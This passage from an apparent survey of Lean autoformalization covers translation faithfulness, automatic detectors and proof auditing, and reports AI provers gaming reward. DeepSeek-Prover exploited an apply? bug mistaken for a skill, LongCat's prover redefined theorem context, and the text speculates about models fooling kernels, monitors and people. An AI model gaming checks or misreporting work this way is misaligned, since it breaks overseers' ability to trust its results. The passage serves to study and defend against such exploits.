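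Correcting the benchmark so that the formal and informal versions matched recovered part of the loss. With a different translator and prover, the score on the test problems rose from 49.2 to 69.7 percent. These models are now old, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest. But at least five versions of miniF2F are in use and, as Ammanamanchi and colleagues complain, papers often do not specify which one they used.

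### Translating mistakes

Benchmarks of this kind mostly contain correct mathematics, so they do not show whether a translator preserves mistakes. Cornish and colleagues tested this in 2026 with 12,784 steps from correct solutions to mathematical problems. GPT-5.2 made each step invalid with a small change, such as altering a number. Eight AI systems translated both versions into Lean, and a separate prover tried to prove or disprove each translation.

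As the previous section explained, a translation is unfaithful if the prover disproves a valid step or proves an invalid one. Cornish and colleagues call these failures error induction and silent correction. The test cannot detect other changes of meaning, which they call semantic drift, so they calculate only a minimum rate of unfaithfulness:

minimum rate = ½ × (valid steps disproved) + ½ × (invalid steps proved) + (translations that fail to compile)

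Each term in brackets is a percentage. The rates for valid and invalid steps are halved because each kind makes up half of the material. If a hypothetical system had 4 percent of valid steps disproved, 30 percent of invalid steps proved, and 10 percent of its translations fail to compile, its minimum rate would be 2 + 15 + 10 = 27 percent. A weak prover can make the minimum too low but not too high, provided that the original steps are valid and the altered ones invalid. Three language models judged 97.8 percent of the alterations effective, and human annotators who checked a sample of 219 agreed with GPT-5.2 in 95.9 percent of cases.

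All four specialised translators often corrected errors silently. Goedel was the best of them at preserving valid steps but generally the worst at preserving invalid ones. It still had the lowest minimum rate of the four, because few of its translations failed to compile and few of its valid steps became false. Someone checking proofs could therefore choose the wrong translator by relying on the combined score. The four general-purpose models, which included Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, made fewer silent corrections than the specialised translators. They are also more recent and much larger, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of specialised training. Still, Cornish and colleagues think that training translators to produce provable statements makes them more likely to fix errors.

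Goedel did even worse when a simple program, rather than GPT-5.2, altered the steps. On the three harder sets of problems, the share of altered steps that the prover could prove rose by 9 to 11 percentage points. One possible reason is that crude errors are easier to notice and correct. Another is that the program sometimes leaves a step true, as when it changes "17 is odd" to "13 is odd". The second reason cannot easily explain the whole rise, because the share rose by at most 5 points for any other specialised translator given the same altered steps.

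Students' mistakes give a more natural test. *LeanSide* reports 23 study sessions in a university linear algebra course, in which students submitted 137 proofs. Two researchers who knew the course material compared the steps with their Lean translations, and the instructor settled disagreements. They judged the translations unfaithful for 18 of 1,038 correct steps (about 2 percent) and 22 of 117 incorrect steps (about 19 percent). The combined rate was only 3.5 percent because most steps were correct. Reporting that rate alone would make the system look reliable and hide its much higher error rate on incorrect steps, which most need checking.

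Besides the silent repairs, some of these errors occurred when the wording of a student's step was ambiguous or didn't amount to a definite claim, and the system produced a stronger claim than the student had meant.

### Automatic tests of faithfulness

Few projects can afford experts for every translation, so researchers have built automatic detectors. They differ in what information they need.

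| Detector | Inputs | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence check | Candidate and a trusted formal statement | Can a program prove each from the other? |
| Back-translation | Source text and candidate | Does the candidate still match after translation back into words? |
| Counterexample search | Candidate only | Is it false for some values, or are its assumptions impossible? |
| Consequence probes | Source text and candidate | Does the candidate imply what the source should imply? |
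| Model judge | Source text, candidate, and sometimes context | Does a language model find a difference in meaning? |

#### Equivalence to a reference

An equivalence checker tries to prove the candidate from the reference, and then the reference from the candidate. Its tools must be restricted because any two proved theorems are provably equivalent (see the previous section). A checker that could use all of Mathlib might therefore match a candidate with an unrelated theorem. Poiroux and colleagues begin with a search tactic that is allowed to close the proof only if it uses the other statement, and then try a fixed series of further tactics.

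They tested their checker on 3,752 translations that people had labelled, of which 1,142 were correct. It recognised 48.3 percent of the correct ones, compared with 30.9 percent for a simpler version, so a rejection is weak evidence of an error. Such a checker can fail when two translations use different definitions that mathematicians treat as interchangeable. Ammanamanchi and colleagues give the example of a perfect set, which one version of ProofNet defines using closed sets and cluster points and a later version defines using Mathlib's own definition. Somebody has to prove in Lean that the two definitions are equivalent before a program can swap them.

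The checker contains no language model, but it can still be less accurate on the output of newer translators. In the experiment by Dai and colleagues, two methods of judging equivalence disagreed by 7 percentage points on translations made without compiler feedback, and by 26 to 37 points on those made with it. Between 30 and 56 percent of the correct translations that the symbolic method wrongly rejected had been rewritten to satisfy the compiler. A developer could therefore report different accuracies for the same translations depending on which method they used.

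The checker also inherits every mistake in the reference. If the reference omits a condition, a faithful translation fails the test and a translation with the same omission passes. *Ground False* found that both effects make good and bad translators look more alike. Even with DeepSeek V4-Pro, Dai and colleagues could not remove the last errors, which came from two mistakes in the reference statements.

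#### Translating back

Back-translation needs no reference. A language model turns the Lean code into words, and a model then compares these with the source in a separate call. For repair B above, the words might be "If r is rational and x is real, then r + x is irrational", which makes the missing condition easy to see.

Ospanov and colleagues compared a language-model judge with human reviewers on translations by two older systems, Herald and Kimina, each of which had up to 128 attempts per problem. The judge accepted a Herald translation for 97.5 percent of the test problems, while the reviewers accepted one for 62.7 percent. For Kimina, the figures were 98.4 and 90.6 percent. But with only one attempt per problem, a language-model judge was too strict, accepting 58.6 percent of Kimina's translations when people accepted 88.1 percent.

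Repeated attempts probably explain the reversal. Even a judge that rejects many good translations can let a bad one through if the translator keeps trying. If the judge wrongly accepts 5 percent of bad translations, it has about a 64 percent chance of accepting at least one of 20 independent bad translations. Developers who generate many candidates and keep the first that passes therefore need a judge with a much lower error rate than those who test only one.

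Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, add a third translation, which turns the recovered words back into formal code. A solver then checks whether the two versions of the code are logically equivalent. The researchers tested this method on 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law, using Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. After attempts at repair, the rules that still failed the solver's check showed 1.4 to 2.5 times as much change in meaning as those that passed. A smaller language model measured this change by comparing the original words with the recovered ones, so the result shows that two automatic measures tend to agree, but not how often either agrees with an expert. The result also may not carry over from statutes to mathematics.

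The two pieces of code can agree and both be wrong. Consider the sentence "If V is a vector space over F and v + v = 0, then v = 0", from a book in which F always stands for the real or complex numbers. Without this context, a translator takes F to be any field. The back-translation reads "V is a vector space over F", just like the source, and the next translation makes F an arbitrary field again. The solver finds the two versions equivalent, but the formal statement is false, because over the field with two elements v + v is always 0. Amrollahi and colleagues acknowledge that agreement is necessary but not sufficient. They use separate calls with no shared memory, but a model can still make the same mistake twice.

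#### Searching for counterexamples

Some programs test the formal statement without looking at the source. The automatic checks by Ammanamanchi and colleagues, described in the previous section, are an example. They look for counterexamples, contradictory assumptions, and operations with unusual conventions in Lean, such as division. When a checker finds a division, it tries to prove that the divisor is never zero, and warns only if it cannot.

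A counterexample that Lean has checked proves that the statement is false. The warnings are less reliable, because the condition that makes an operation safe may be somewhere the checker does not check. For instance, it may warn about division by zero even when the divisor's type contains only positive numbers. Ammanamanchi and colleagues use a language model to remove some of these false alarms.

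A search for counterexamples cannot detect an unfaithful statement that happens to be true. In the ProofNet audit by *Ground False*, 104 of the 204 unfaithful statements were false, so even a perfect search would have found only about half of the errors. Checking for contradictory assumptions could find some of the others. When the search does find a counterexample, that doesn't show whether the translation is wrong or the original claim was false.

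#### Testing the consequences

Mohammad and Sheikh propose a detector that does use the source. A language model uses the informal statement to generate probes, which are other statements that should or should not follow from it. The detector translates the probes into Lean and tests whether they follow from the candidate. For the sentence about r and x, "1 + √2 is irrational" should follow and "0 + 0 is irrational" should not. Repair B implies both, so it fails the second probe.

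If each probe has probability α of revealing the error, independently of the others, then (1/α) · ln(1/δ) probes are enough to keep the chance of missing it below δ. Mohammad and Sheikh estimate α at 0.31 for type drift, the hardest to detect of their four kinds of error, so about 15 probes should reduce the chance of a miss to 1 percent. The calculation assumes that Lean's tactics can always determine whether a probe follows, but they fail to prove about 7 percent of provable probes within the 30-second time limit.

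On their benchmark of 2,183 pairs, the detector caught 89.6 percent of unfaithful translations and wrongly flagged 3.0 percent of faithful ones. A language-model judge caught 63.3 percent, and checking whether the code compiles caught 41.2 percent. The four kinds of error are defined as ones that leave the code well-typed, so the compilation result is surprising and makes it less clear what the benchmark measures.

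The method also has a logical problem. The previous section's trivial version of the extreme value theorem, in which the maximum may be chosen afresh for every point, is provable, as is the real theorem. Each therefore implies exactly the statements that are provable without it, so a perfect prover could not tell them apart. If the detector does separate such pairs, it must be because limited tactics find a short proof of a probe from one theorem but not from the other. Stronger provers might therefore make it worse at detecting trivial theorems. Mohammad and Sheikh recognise a narrower limitation, which they call convention drift, where two conventions lead to the same answer on every probe.

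#### Language models as judges

A model judge can use anything in the source, including surrounding text that the other detectors ignore. That text matters because a theorem in a book depends on definitions and conventions from earlier pages. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* gives an example from Sheldon Axler's textbook *Linear Algebra Done Right*, where F stands for either the real or the complex numbers. ProofNet's formal version of one exercise covers only the complex numbers. Nobody could find the error by reading the exercise alone, because the convention is elsewhere in the book.

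To test judges on such cases, four experts annotated 460 pairs of informal and formal statements, together with their context. They connected each phrase to the corresponding code and marked every defect. Eight models, including several released in 2026, then attempted the same task. The best was GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. Its verdicts on whether whole statements were faithful, inferred from its annotations, were 93.1 percent accurate, averaged over faithful and unfaithful statements.

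Astra was much less successful at finding individual defects. Its F1 score, which combines the share of reported defects that are real with the share of real defects that the model reports, was 47.8 percent, with partial credit for marking roughly the right passage. Astra found every defect in only 34.3 percent of the unfaithful statements, and in 4.5 percent of those with two or more. When a statement had exactly two defects, Astra found one of them in 68 percent of cases, compared with the 48 percent expected if finding one defect did not affect the chance of finding the other. A person who corrects the one defect that Astra reports may therefore still have a wrong statement.

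Most failures came from defects that the models never connected to the relevant code. Astra missed the connection for 68.6 percent of context-dependent defects, even though it had the context.

A further test gave the models 146 pairs without the informal context. For 85 of these pairs, the remaining text allowed one reading under which the formal statement was faithful and another under which it was not, so the correct answer was that its faithfulness could not be determined. Astra, which did best, gave that answer in 28.2 percent of cases. When given the missing context, however, it judged both readings correctly for 96.9 percent of the pairs. For 52 of the 85, it judged both readings correctly with the context but gave a definite verdict in all three trials without it.

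Astra evidently filled the gap with its own assumption. A translator given the same incomplete text has to make an assumption too, and a judge that makes the same assumption will approve the result. Using a different model as the judge may help, but models trained on the same textbooks and library may share assumptions. Giving the judge the full context is safer, provided someone knows which earlier pages the statement depends on.

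## What provers do when a flawed statement or checker is rewarded

Some misformalized statements get past every detector in the previous section and are given to AI provers as problems to solve. Developers increasingly train provers on whether a proof checker accepts their proofs. The checker cannot detect misstated problems, so flaws in statements and checkers can affect what the provers learn.

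### Training on a checker's verdict

In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, a program scores them, and the training software adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Lean suits this method because it can score a proof without human help. *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical setup, used at the Chinese company DeepSeek. In each round, the prover makes 32 attempts at each of 256 problems. An attempt earns 1 if Lean verifies the proof and 0 otherwise.

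The training software scores each attempt by subtracting the average reward for all attempts at the same problem from that attempt's reward, as *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) explains. If one attempt in 32 succeeds, the average is 1/32, or about 0.03, so before any rescaling the success counts for 0.97 and each failure for −0.03. If 31 succeed, each success counts for only 0.03. If all succeed or all fail, every attempt counts for 0 and the model learns nothing from the problem.

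If a problem is too hard for the prover but one attempt in a group of 32 passes because of a flaw in the statement or the checker, that attempt counts for 0.97, the most that any attempt in the group can get. Training therefore reinforces a shortcut most strongly on the problems that the prover cannot solve properly. Even if the shortcut starts out rare, turning up once in 1,000 attempts, a round of 8,192 attempts contains about eight examples.

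The way developers choose problems can make this worse. Ren and colleagues train on problems that are hard for their model but within its reach. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026), on a prover from the Chinese company Meituan, describes a stricter rule that admits a problem to reinforcement learning only if the model solves it sometimes but not always. The rule is sensible because the model learns nothing from problems it always or never solves. It should also exclude false statements, since no attempt to prove one should succeed. But if a flaw in the checker occasionally lets a bad proof through, the model appears to solve the false statement sometimes, and the rule admits it as a suitably hard problem.

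Some developers also reward individual steps. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* scores each tactic and counts every tactic after the first error as failed. This gives the model more detailed feedback, but the scores still depend on what Lean reports. If Lean failed to report an error, both the faulty step and the proof would presumably get full marks.

A prover can exploit a flaw without intending to deceive. A Lean user called GasStationManager made this point in reply to Rute (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List*. If a model happens on an exploit during training, it will keep using it, because training rewards the result as a correct proof. Ammanamanchi and colleagues predict that provers trained this way will find and exploit any loophole that increases reward. "Any" is too strong, because training can reinforce a loophole only after some attempt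 hits on it. But with thousands of attempts per round, simple loopholes are unlikely to stay hidden for long.

### How a few bad statements can supply most of the solutions

Misstated problems can also distort results when nobody is training the prover. Running a finished prover on a list of open problems and then looking at the ones it solved selects for easy statements. This favors misstated problems because they are often much easier than the real ones.

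Suppose 5 of 100 formalized open problems are misstated, and one prover solves 2 percent of the sound problems and 60 percent of the misstated ones. A stronger prover might solve 40 percent of the sound problems and 95 percent of the misstated ones.

| | Weaker prover | Stronger prover |
|---|---|---|
| Sound problems solved | 95 × 0.02 = 1.9 | 95 × 0.40 = 38 |
| Misstated problems solved | 5 × 0.60 = 3.0 | 5 × 0.95 = 4.75 |
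| Total "solutions" | 4.9 | 42.75 |
| Share that are artefacts | 61% | 11% |

Only 5 percent of the problems are misstated, but they account for 61 percent of the weaker prover's expected solutions. If m is the fraction of problems that are misstated and r is the solve rate on misstated problems divided by the rate on sound ones, the share of artefacts is

mr / (mr + 1 − m).

The ratio r is 30 for the weaker prover and about 2.4 for the stronger one. If 5 percent of problems are misstated, artefacts make up half of the solutions when r is 19 and 5 percent when r is 1. The first few solutions from a list of very hard problems therefore deserve the most suspicion. As provers improve, the share of artefacts falls, although their number rises slightly (from 3 to 4.75 here).

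Five in 100 is plausible. In the audit described earlier of 100 statements from Google DeepMind's collection, the three that were weaker than intended could have produced artefacts. Some of the four unprovable statements could have as well, if the prover also looked for disproofs.

Erdős's Problem 124 is much easier as written than in another version. It is about writing every sufficiently large whole number as a sum of powers of certain bases. The AI prover Aristotle proved the written version, which lets the sums include the zeroth power, 1. Its proof does not settle the harder version, which excludes the lowest powers.

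Problem 728 is about factorials, such as 4! = 4 · 3 · 2 · 1. In simplified form, it asks whether there are infinitely many whole numbers a, b and n such that a!b! divides n!(a + b − n)! and a + b exceeds n by more than a fixed multiple of log n. This wording allows a and b to both equal n. In that case both products are n! · n!, so the first divides the second, and a + b exceeds n by n, which is enough once n is large. Lean would correctly accept this short answer to the question as written. Erdős is thought to have intended a harder question, in which a and b must stay well below n.

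### DeepSeek's "skill discovery"

DeepSeek's prover came in two sizes, with 7 billion and 671 billion adjustable parameters. In April 2025 Ren and colleagues reported that the smaller one had unexpectedly solved 13 PutnamBench problems that the larger one had not, which raised the total from 49 to 62. They noticed that many of the smaller model's proofs used two library facts about cardinal numbers, which measure the sizes of sets, and that the larger model did not use these facts. They presented this as a skill the smaller model had discovered through reinforcement learning.

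Lean users started discussing the paper on April 30. Within 20 hours one of them, Wang Jingting, pointed out that both sample proofs used the search tactic `apply?` and seemed to prove nothing of substance. Participants in the discussion (Jiang, Tsoukalas and colleagues, 2025, *DeepSeek-Prover V2*) traced the cause to the `apply?` bug described earlier. In DeepSeek's old version of Lean, the bug appeared if the proof also took a certain technical detour, which the facts about cardinal numbers provided. Lean then reported no problem but did not add the theorem to its environment, so the kernel had never accepted a proof. DeepSeek's checking apparently relied on Lean's messages, so a file without an error message earned the reward.

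Thomas Zhu, who ran many of the tests, first thought the combination was a coincidence, but changed his mind because the smaller model brought in cardinal numbers "completely out of the blue". Huajian Xin, who had worked on the previous version of the prover, said that version's checking also relied on warnings, but that he had not seen `apply?` in any of its proofs. This suggests that the new version learned the trick during training, though nobody in the discussion could inspect that training.

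DeepSeek revised the paper that summer. According to the Lean users who read the revision, DeepSeek acknowledges in it that the smaller model passed several PutnamBench problems through the bug, but says the larger model's output did not show this behaviour. GasStationManager questioned the claim about the larger model. The solutions DeepSeek first released for miniF2F included a bad proof that used `apply?`. This proof was missing from the revision, and the larger model's score in the relevant category had dropped from 18 out of 18 to 17. This is circumstantial evidence that the larger model also exploited the bug at least once.

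The larger model's main result was almost unchanged. George Tsoukalas, who runs the PutnamBench leaderboard, checked the model's 49 proofs with SafeVerify, a tool that compares each proof with a separate copy of the statement, and all of them passed. He then read the proofs alongside the original problems and found that two of the formal statements had small errors that made them much easier. DeepSeek tried the corrected versions, and the total fell to 47, which *Goedel-Prover-V2* later cited as the record to beat. Misstated problems accounted for about 4 percent of the larger model's original 49 solutions, far below the 61 percent in the illustration.

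A weak check can also mislead a search that involves no training. Vamshi and Yang ran a tree search with the smaller model, using rewards from Lean's compiler, and many of the proofs the search found depended on placeholders.

DeepSeek's prover also solved some misstated problems by valid reasoning. In Wieser's thread on Lean's chat site, Zhu reported that it had proved a faulty miniF2F problem by deriving a contradiction, while a rival prover, Kimina, had not solved it. He suggested that reinforcement learning might have taught DeepSeek's prover to recognise such errors. One proof is weak evidence, because looking for a contradiction is an ordinary proof method that a prover may try on every problem. The revised paper gives a second example, from the benchmark CombiBench, in which the model exploited assumptions that contradict each other.

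### Fixing the statement before the search

A prover that can edit the text around a theorem can make the problem easier by changing what the theorem means. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* reports severe reward hacking during training when that text was left editable, and the team had to repair the reward before resuming. Its evaluations also check that the model has not changed any of the theorems.

A participant in the DeepSeek discussion showed how little editing this takes with a short file that redefines `Real.sqrt`, Lean's name for the square root, as the function that returns its input unchanged. The next lines prove that 2 is the square root of 2 with the single word `rfl`. SafeVerify rejected the file because the separate copy of the statement was about Lean's original square root, while the theorem Lean had stored was about `id 2`, which is 2.

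To prevent this, someone has to write the statement, test it and lock it against changes by the prover before the search starts. They also have to lock the definitions, notation and imports that give the statement its meaning. The prover can still add its own lemmas, provided that a tool such as Comparator compares the final theorem with the locked copy.

For training, GasStationManager advises developers to use the safest available checks from the start, even if they are slower, because it is worse to discover a problem after spending the computing time. Ammanamanchi and colleagues also want the reward to include the strictest verification. The slowness of strict checks is an obstacle, as the developer of Comparator found, but most attempts at hard problems fail even a quick check, so a developer could run the slow check only on the attempts that pass the quick one.

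The testing should come before the search because someone who repairs a statement after seeing a proof knows which version the prover can prove, and may be tempted to decide that this version was the intended one. People also tend to examine the solved problems and leave faulty unsolved ones on the list. If someone finds an error after the search, the fair procedure, which Tsoukalas followed, is to stop counting the old proof and have the prover attempt the corrected problem.

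Fixing most of the misstated problems can still leave a noticeable share of artefacts among a prover's solutions. If someone repairs four of the five misstated problems in the illustration before the weaker prover starts, it will solve on average 99 × 0.02 = 1.98 sound problems and 0.6 misstated ones, so 23 percent of its solutions will be artefacts.

The person or system that corrects flawed statements should also be independent of the prover. The LongCat team found that some official benchmark statements did not match their problems, and replaced them with versions written by its own model. The new statements may well be better, but the model was then tested partly on statements it had written, and its scores are not strictly comparable with those of provers tested on the official ones.

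A prover can help test a statement before anyone freezes it. Rute recommends using one to look for disproofs and contradictory assumptions. He also suggests that benchmark makers write private proofs of the trickier problems, since someone proving a statement is likely to notice a missing condition.

### Evidence that the damage is often limited

Flawed statements can still make good training material. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof trained on a large number of machine-translated statements, and even the unfaithful ones were useful, because a statement with the wrong meaning is still a definite mathematical problem and proving it requires valid reasoning. If a translator turns a question about odd numbers into one about primes, the prover can still learn some number theory.

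Trivial or false statements are less useful, but training methods limit the harm they do. The LongCat team drops a problem from its data generation once the prover has solved it on every attempt for two or more rounds in a row, so trivial statements soon disappear. It keeps problems that the prover has never solved, and the false ones among them waste attempts without teaching the prover anything wrong. During training, a flaw in the checker is therefore much more dangerous than a flaw in a statement, because it rewards invalid reasoning. When somebody announces a result, a flawed statement is the greater danger, because a stricter checker can reject an invalid proof but can't detect that a valid proof is of the wrong statement.

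Many bad statements can also be caught by looking at their proofs. People should recheck the statement when a hard open problem gets an unusually short proof, or when a proof doesn't use some of the assumptions. The bad miniF2F proof from DeepSeek's first release was supposed to show that if the product of n non-negative numbers is 1, then their sum is at least n. One of the Lean users compiled it in another version of Lean and got a warning that the proof never used the assumption about the product. Without that assumption the claim is false, since all the numbers could be 0.

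However, length is an unreliable signal with AI provers because they often pad their proofs. One proof that DeepSeek printed runs for about ten pages, and Floris van Doorn picked out a passage that keeps repeating the same few facts. A reader could easily miss a trivial argument in a proof like that.

*ProofGate*, by Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu, audited 438 published miniF2F proofs from DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and 197 from Kimina, and found few problems with the checking. None contained a `sorry`, and only 11 (all from Kimina) relied on anything beyond the standard axioms, because they used `native_decide`. DeepSeek's first release had 439 proofs, so the audit probably covered a later version, after the company had removed the bad one. The audit flagged more problems with the statements. An automatic measure of text similarity marked 15.2 percent of DeepSeek's test items as not matching the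 original problems, but text similarity is a crude way to judge mathematical meaning.

The audit could not assess Goedel-Prover-V2 because the files released as its miniF2F proofs were the problem statements with `sorry` in place of the proofs.

### A wager on the next case

In September 2026 two specialists in formal verification bet $256 on whether a flawed proof will get past both Comparator and human experts. One, who also works in cybersecurity, bets that within a year somebody will publish an AI-generated Lean proof of a significant result that passes Comparator but turns out to be flawed, and that at least two experienced Lean programmers will discuss it without anyone finding the flaw in the first 48 hours. The flaw can be a subtle error in the statement or a bug in Lean. The other, who writes and reviews programs that extend Lean, bets against this.

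Both sides of the bet expect that people will find more soundness bugs in Lean and that some AI systems will exploit them. They disagree about how quickly experts would notice.

The security specialist argues that companies have strong financial reasons to train models on Lean, and that reinforcement learning keeps producing models that cheat. He thinks models may already have cheated by exploiting bugs in Lean's kernel, because it is unclear whether OpenAI found all the soundness bugs it reported by looking for them or came across some when its models used them to earn reward. His experience in security has also taught him not to rule out strange attacks, such as an innocent-looking tactic that might corrupt the computer's memory in a way no reader of the code would suspect. Both men worry that a model trained to get past the kernel and a company's monitoring systems would also be good at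 fooling people.

The Lean programmer argues that hacks are brittle and that Lean offers many ways to inspect a proof. The elaborator would have caught the malformed definition in the Collatz "disproof", and a script could run the same test on a whole project by writing out every definition as ordinary source code. Code that interferes with how Lean works has to call certain distinctive functions, which reviewers can often find with a text search. Because Comparator works from inert data, experts can study a suspicious proof without exposing their computers to it. He worries most about volume, because a small exploit could hide in 100 million lines of generated code.

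DeepSeek's case gives some support to each side. Outsiders questioned the bogus proofs within 20 hours, although Comparator would have rejected them anyway. DeepSeek's own researchers had examined the same proofs and mistaken the exploit for a skill. Tsoukalas did not report the two misstated PutnamBench problems until almost five weeks after the paper appeared, though he spent part of that time obtaining and checking the proofs.

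A misleading statement therefore looks like the security specialist's best chance of winning. Most of the Lean programmer's arguments concern bugs in Lean, and he admits he has said little about errors in the trusted statement. Experts would probably notice such an error within two days in a famous problem with a short statement, but they would have much more to read for a result that needs hundreds of new definitions.

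The terms also favour the Lean programmer in one respect. The security specialist wins only if somebody finds the flaw within the year, so a false proof that went undetected would count as a win for the programmer.

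## How people confirm that a statement means what was intended

A proof checker verifies that a proof establishes a formal statement, but a person has to confirm that the statement expresses the intended mathematics. Pollack advised reading the statement and the definitions it depends on, and leaving the proof to the machine. Tests can support this kind of reading, which is called an audit, but they can't replace it.

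### Reading the definitions

One of Erdős's questions is about weird numbers. A number is abundant if its proper divisors (the divisors smaller than the number) add up to more than the number. It is semiperfect if some of its proper divisors add up to exactly the number. For example, 12 is semiperfect because 2 + 4 + 6 = 12. A weird number is abundant but not semiperfect. The proper divisors of 70 are 1, 2, 5, 7, 10, 14 and 35, which add up to 74. To get 70, one would have to leave out divisors that add up to 4, and no combination of them does, so 70 is weird.

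Erdős's question is whether a weird number can be odd. Suppose an AI system submits a long Lean file which claims to prove that it can't, and the file contains these lines:

```lean
def Abundant (n : ℕ) : Prop := n < ∑ d ∈ n.properDivisors, d
def Semiperfect (n : ℕ) : Prop := ∃ s ⊆ n.divisors, ∑ d ∈ s, d = n
def Weird (n : ℕ) : Prop := Abundant n ∧ ¬ Semiperfect n

theorem weird_even (n : ℕ) (h : Weird n) : Even n
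```

The auditor first lists everything the theorem depends on. The theorem uses `Weird` and `Even`. `Weird` uses `Abundant` and `Semiperfect`, which use divisors, sums and subsets. A program can produce this list, since Comparator already follows the same dependencies when it compares two statements. The list should include any variables declared before the theorem and the definitions that give symbols such as `+` their meaning.

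Next the auditor separates library definitions from new ones. `Even`, `divisors` and `properDivisors` come from Mathlib, so people have already reviewed them and many others use them. `Abundant`, `Semiperfect` and `Weird` are new, so the auditor has to read them closely. The library definitions still need a quick look, because Mathlib's reviewers have made sure that `divisors` is sensible but can't know whether it is the right definition for this theorem.

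Mathlib's divisors of n include n itself, which is wrong for this theorem about weird numbers. Every positive number therefore counts as "semiperfect", because the set containing only n adds up to n. No number is weird under this definition, so the theorem is vacuously true.

The auditor finds this without looking at the proof, however long it is. The proof could introduce 500 more definitions, some of them badly named or pointless, without changing the audit, because the theorem's statement doesn't mention them. But the statement does use `Semiperfect`, and replacing `properDivisors` with `divisors` in that definition would make Erdős's question trivial, so a new definition in a statement deserves almost as much suspicion as a new axiom.

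### The Kepler conjecture, read line by line

Mark Adams tried this kind of audit on Flyspeck, Thomas Hales's large formal proof of the Kepler conjecture that no packing of equal spheres is denser than the pyramid grocers use to stack oranges. In *Proof Auditing Formalised Mathematics* (2016), he proposes three stages. The auditor reruns the project, exports the proof to a separate, more trustworthy system, and then examines only what that system has stored at the end: the display settings, the axioms, and the final theorem with all its supporting definitions.

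Adams applied this to the main part of Flyspeck, about 450,000 lines of proof scripts that expand into 1.3 billion elementary steps. The formal statement that he had to read is short. For every packing V there is a constant c such that, for every r ≥ 1,

number of points of V within distance r of the origin ≤ πr³/√18 + cr².

The points of V are the centres of spheres of radius 1. Dividing both sides by r³ gives a density of at most π/√18, about 74 percent, plus an error of c/r that vanishes as the container grows. The error term is necessary because a single sphere can completely fill a container of radius 1.

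The statement depends on the definition of a packing, a set in which any two distinct points are at least 2 apart. This is right for spheres of radius 1, which overlap if their centres are closer. If the definition had required a distance of 3 instead, spheres of radius 1.5 around the centres would not overlap, so a large container could hold at most about r³/1.5³, or 0.30r³, centres. The theorem allows 0.74r³, so a student could prove it by comparing volumes. One wrong digit in the definition would have replaced a problem that stood for almost 400 years with an easy one, without changing the text of the theorem itself.

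Adams didn't finish the audit. He names five more definitions that would need reading, including those of distance and the number of elements in a set. He also didn't check the argument that counting centres gives the same limiting density as measuring the volume of the spheres. The theorem he exported had three assumptions, which other parts of the project were supposed to establish. He calls reviewing one form of these assumptions "a mammoth task". He had worked on Flyspeck, so by his own standard he was not an independent auditor.

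Still, Adams shows why reading the proof scripts is a poor substitute. He prints what looks like a typical extract from Flyspeck, then later reveals that he had changed an exponent from 2 to 4, which made the lemma false, and had hidden a trick in the script that made HOL Light accept it. He doubts that a project manager would have noticed this in one of many 5,000-line scripts. Exporting the proof would have exposed the trick, because it doesn't work in the version of HOL Light that records proofs for export. Chow (2025), in *Flyspecking Flyspeck*, concluded from Adams's work that an auditor must be able to export a proof and check it with separate software, and asked whether Lean could do this. Comparator now does this routinely for Lean proofs.

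### Tests that add evidence

A tired reader can miss the difference between `divisors` and `properDivisors`, so it helps to test the definitions as well. Each test is a small theorem about the definitions, and the kernel checks its proof.

Three faulty versions of the weird-number file show what the tests can do. In the first, `Semiperfect` counts n among its own divisors, as above. In the second, `Abundant` has that fault instead. In the third, `Semiperfect` correctly uses proper divisors but allows at most five of them in a sum.

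| Test | `Semiperfect` counts n itself | `Abundant` counts n itself | `Semiperfect` allows only five divisors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prove an expected fact: every perfect number is semiperfect | Missed | Missed | Caught: 496 needs all nine of its proper divisors |
| Check known cases: 12 is semiperfect, 8 is neither abundant nor semiperfect, 70 is weird | Caught by 8 and 70 | Caught by 8 | Missed |
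| Try to prove the negation: some weird number is odd | Missed | Caught: 3 becomes weird | Caught: 945 becomes weird |
| Confirm that the hypothesis can be met: some number is weird | Caught: no number is | Missed | Missed |
| Prove equivalence to a second, correct definition | Caught | Caught | Caught |

Non-examples matter as much as examples. Every true example satisfies a definition that is too broad, so only a case that should fail, such as 8, reveals the error. Checking a few small numbers also can't rule out an error that first appears at a larger one. For example, the limit of five divisors makes no difference below 88, which needs six (1 + 2 + 8 + 11 + 22 + 44). General facts cover infinitely many cases, but a definition that is too broad may satisfy them more easily than the correct one.

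Trying to prove a theorem's negation can't reveal that the theorem is vacuous, but checking whether its hypotheses can be met does, so the two tests work best together. Even when both are used, a hypothesis that some object satisfies can be too strong or too weak.

An equivalence proof is the most powerful test in the table because it compares the definitions on every number. It confirms the first definition only if the second is right. If both authors think that a number counts as its own proper divisor, the proof will succeed and the error will remain. The proof should also show that the definitions are equivalent, not just the final theorems, since any two proved theorems are equivalent.

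In the discussion that Rute started about standards for Lean proofs, Joseph Myers noted that a definition may have enough supporting lemmas for people to be confident that it has the intended meaning, but too few to be convenient for proving significant results. An auditor needs only enough lemmas to be confident of the meaning. But a definition that people have used in many real proofs has been tested much harder than one with a few checks, because users keep running into its edge cases.

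### Pinning a definition down completely

Some objects are completely determined by a few properties, so proving that a formal definition has those properties is a better test than checking examples. The team behind the Liquid Tensor Experiment relied on this. Peter Scholze had challenged Lean's users to verify a theorem by him and Dustin Clausen, which they finished doing in 2022. The formal theorem is essentially one line, stating that certain groups, written Extⁱ, are zero for all i > 0, but its terms depend on a long series of definitions, many of which the team wrote for the project.

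The Lean community's *Definitions in the liquid tensor experiment* explains that the theorem would have been meaningless if the team had defined Ext to be 0, or made a mistake with the same effect. The team therefore added a folder of examples, written for mathematicians with little Lean experience, to show that the definitions behave as they should.

For instance, Lean constructs the real numbers in a technical way that few readers would want to check. The examples show that the result is an ordered field in which every nonempty set with an upper bound has a least upper bound, and every nonempty set with a lower bound has a greatest lower bound. They also show that any other such field is isomorphic to it in exactly one way. Mathematicians know that these properties characterise the real numbers, so readers don't need to check the construction.

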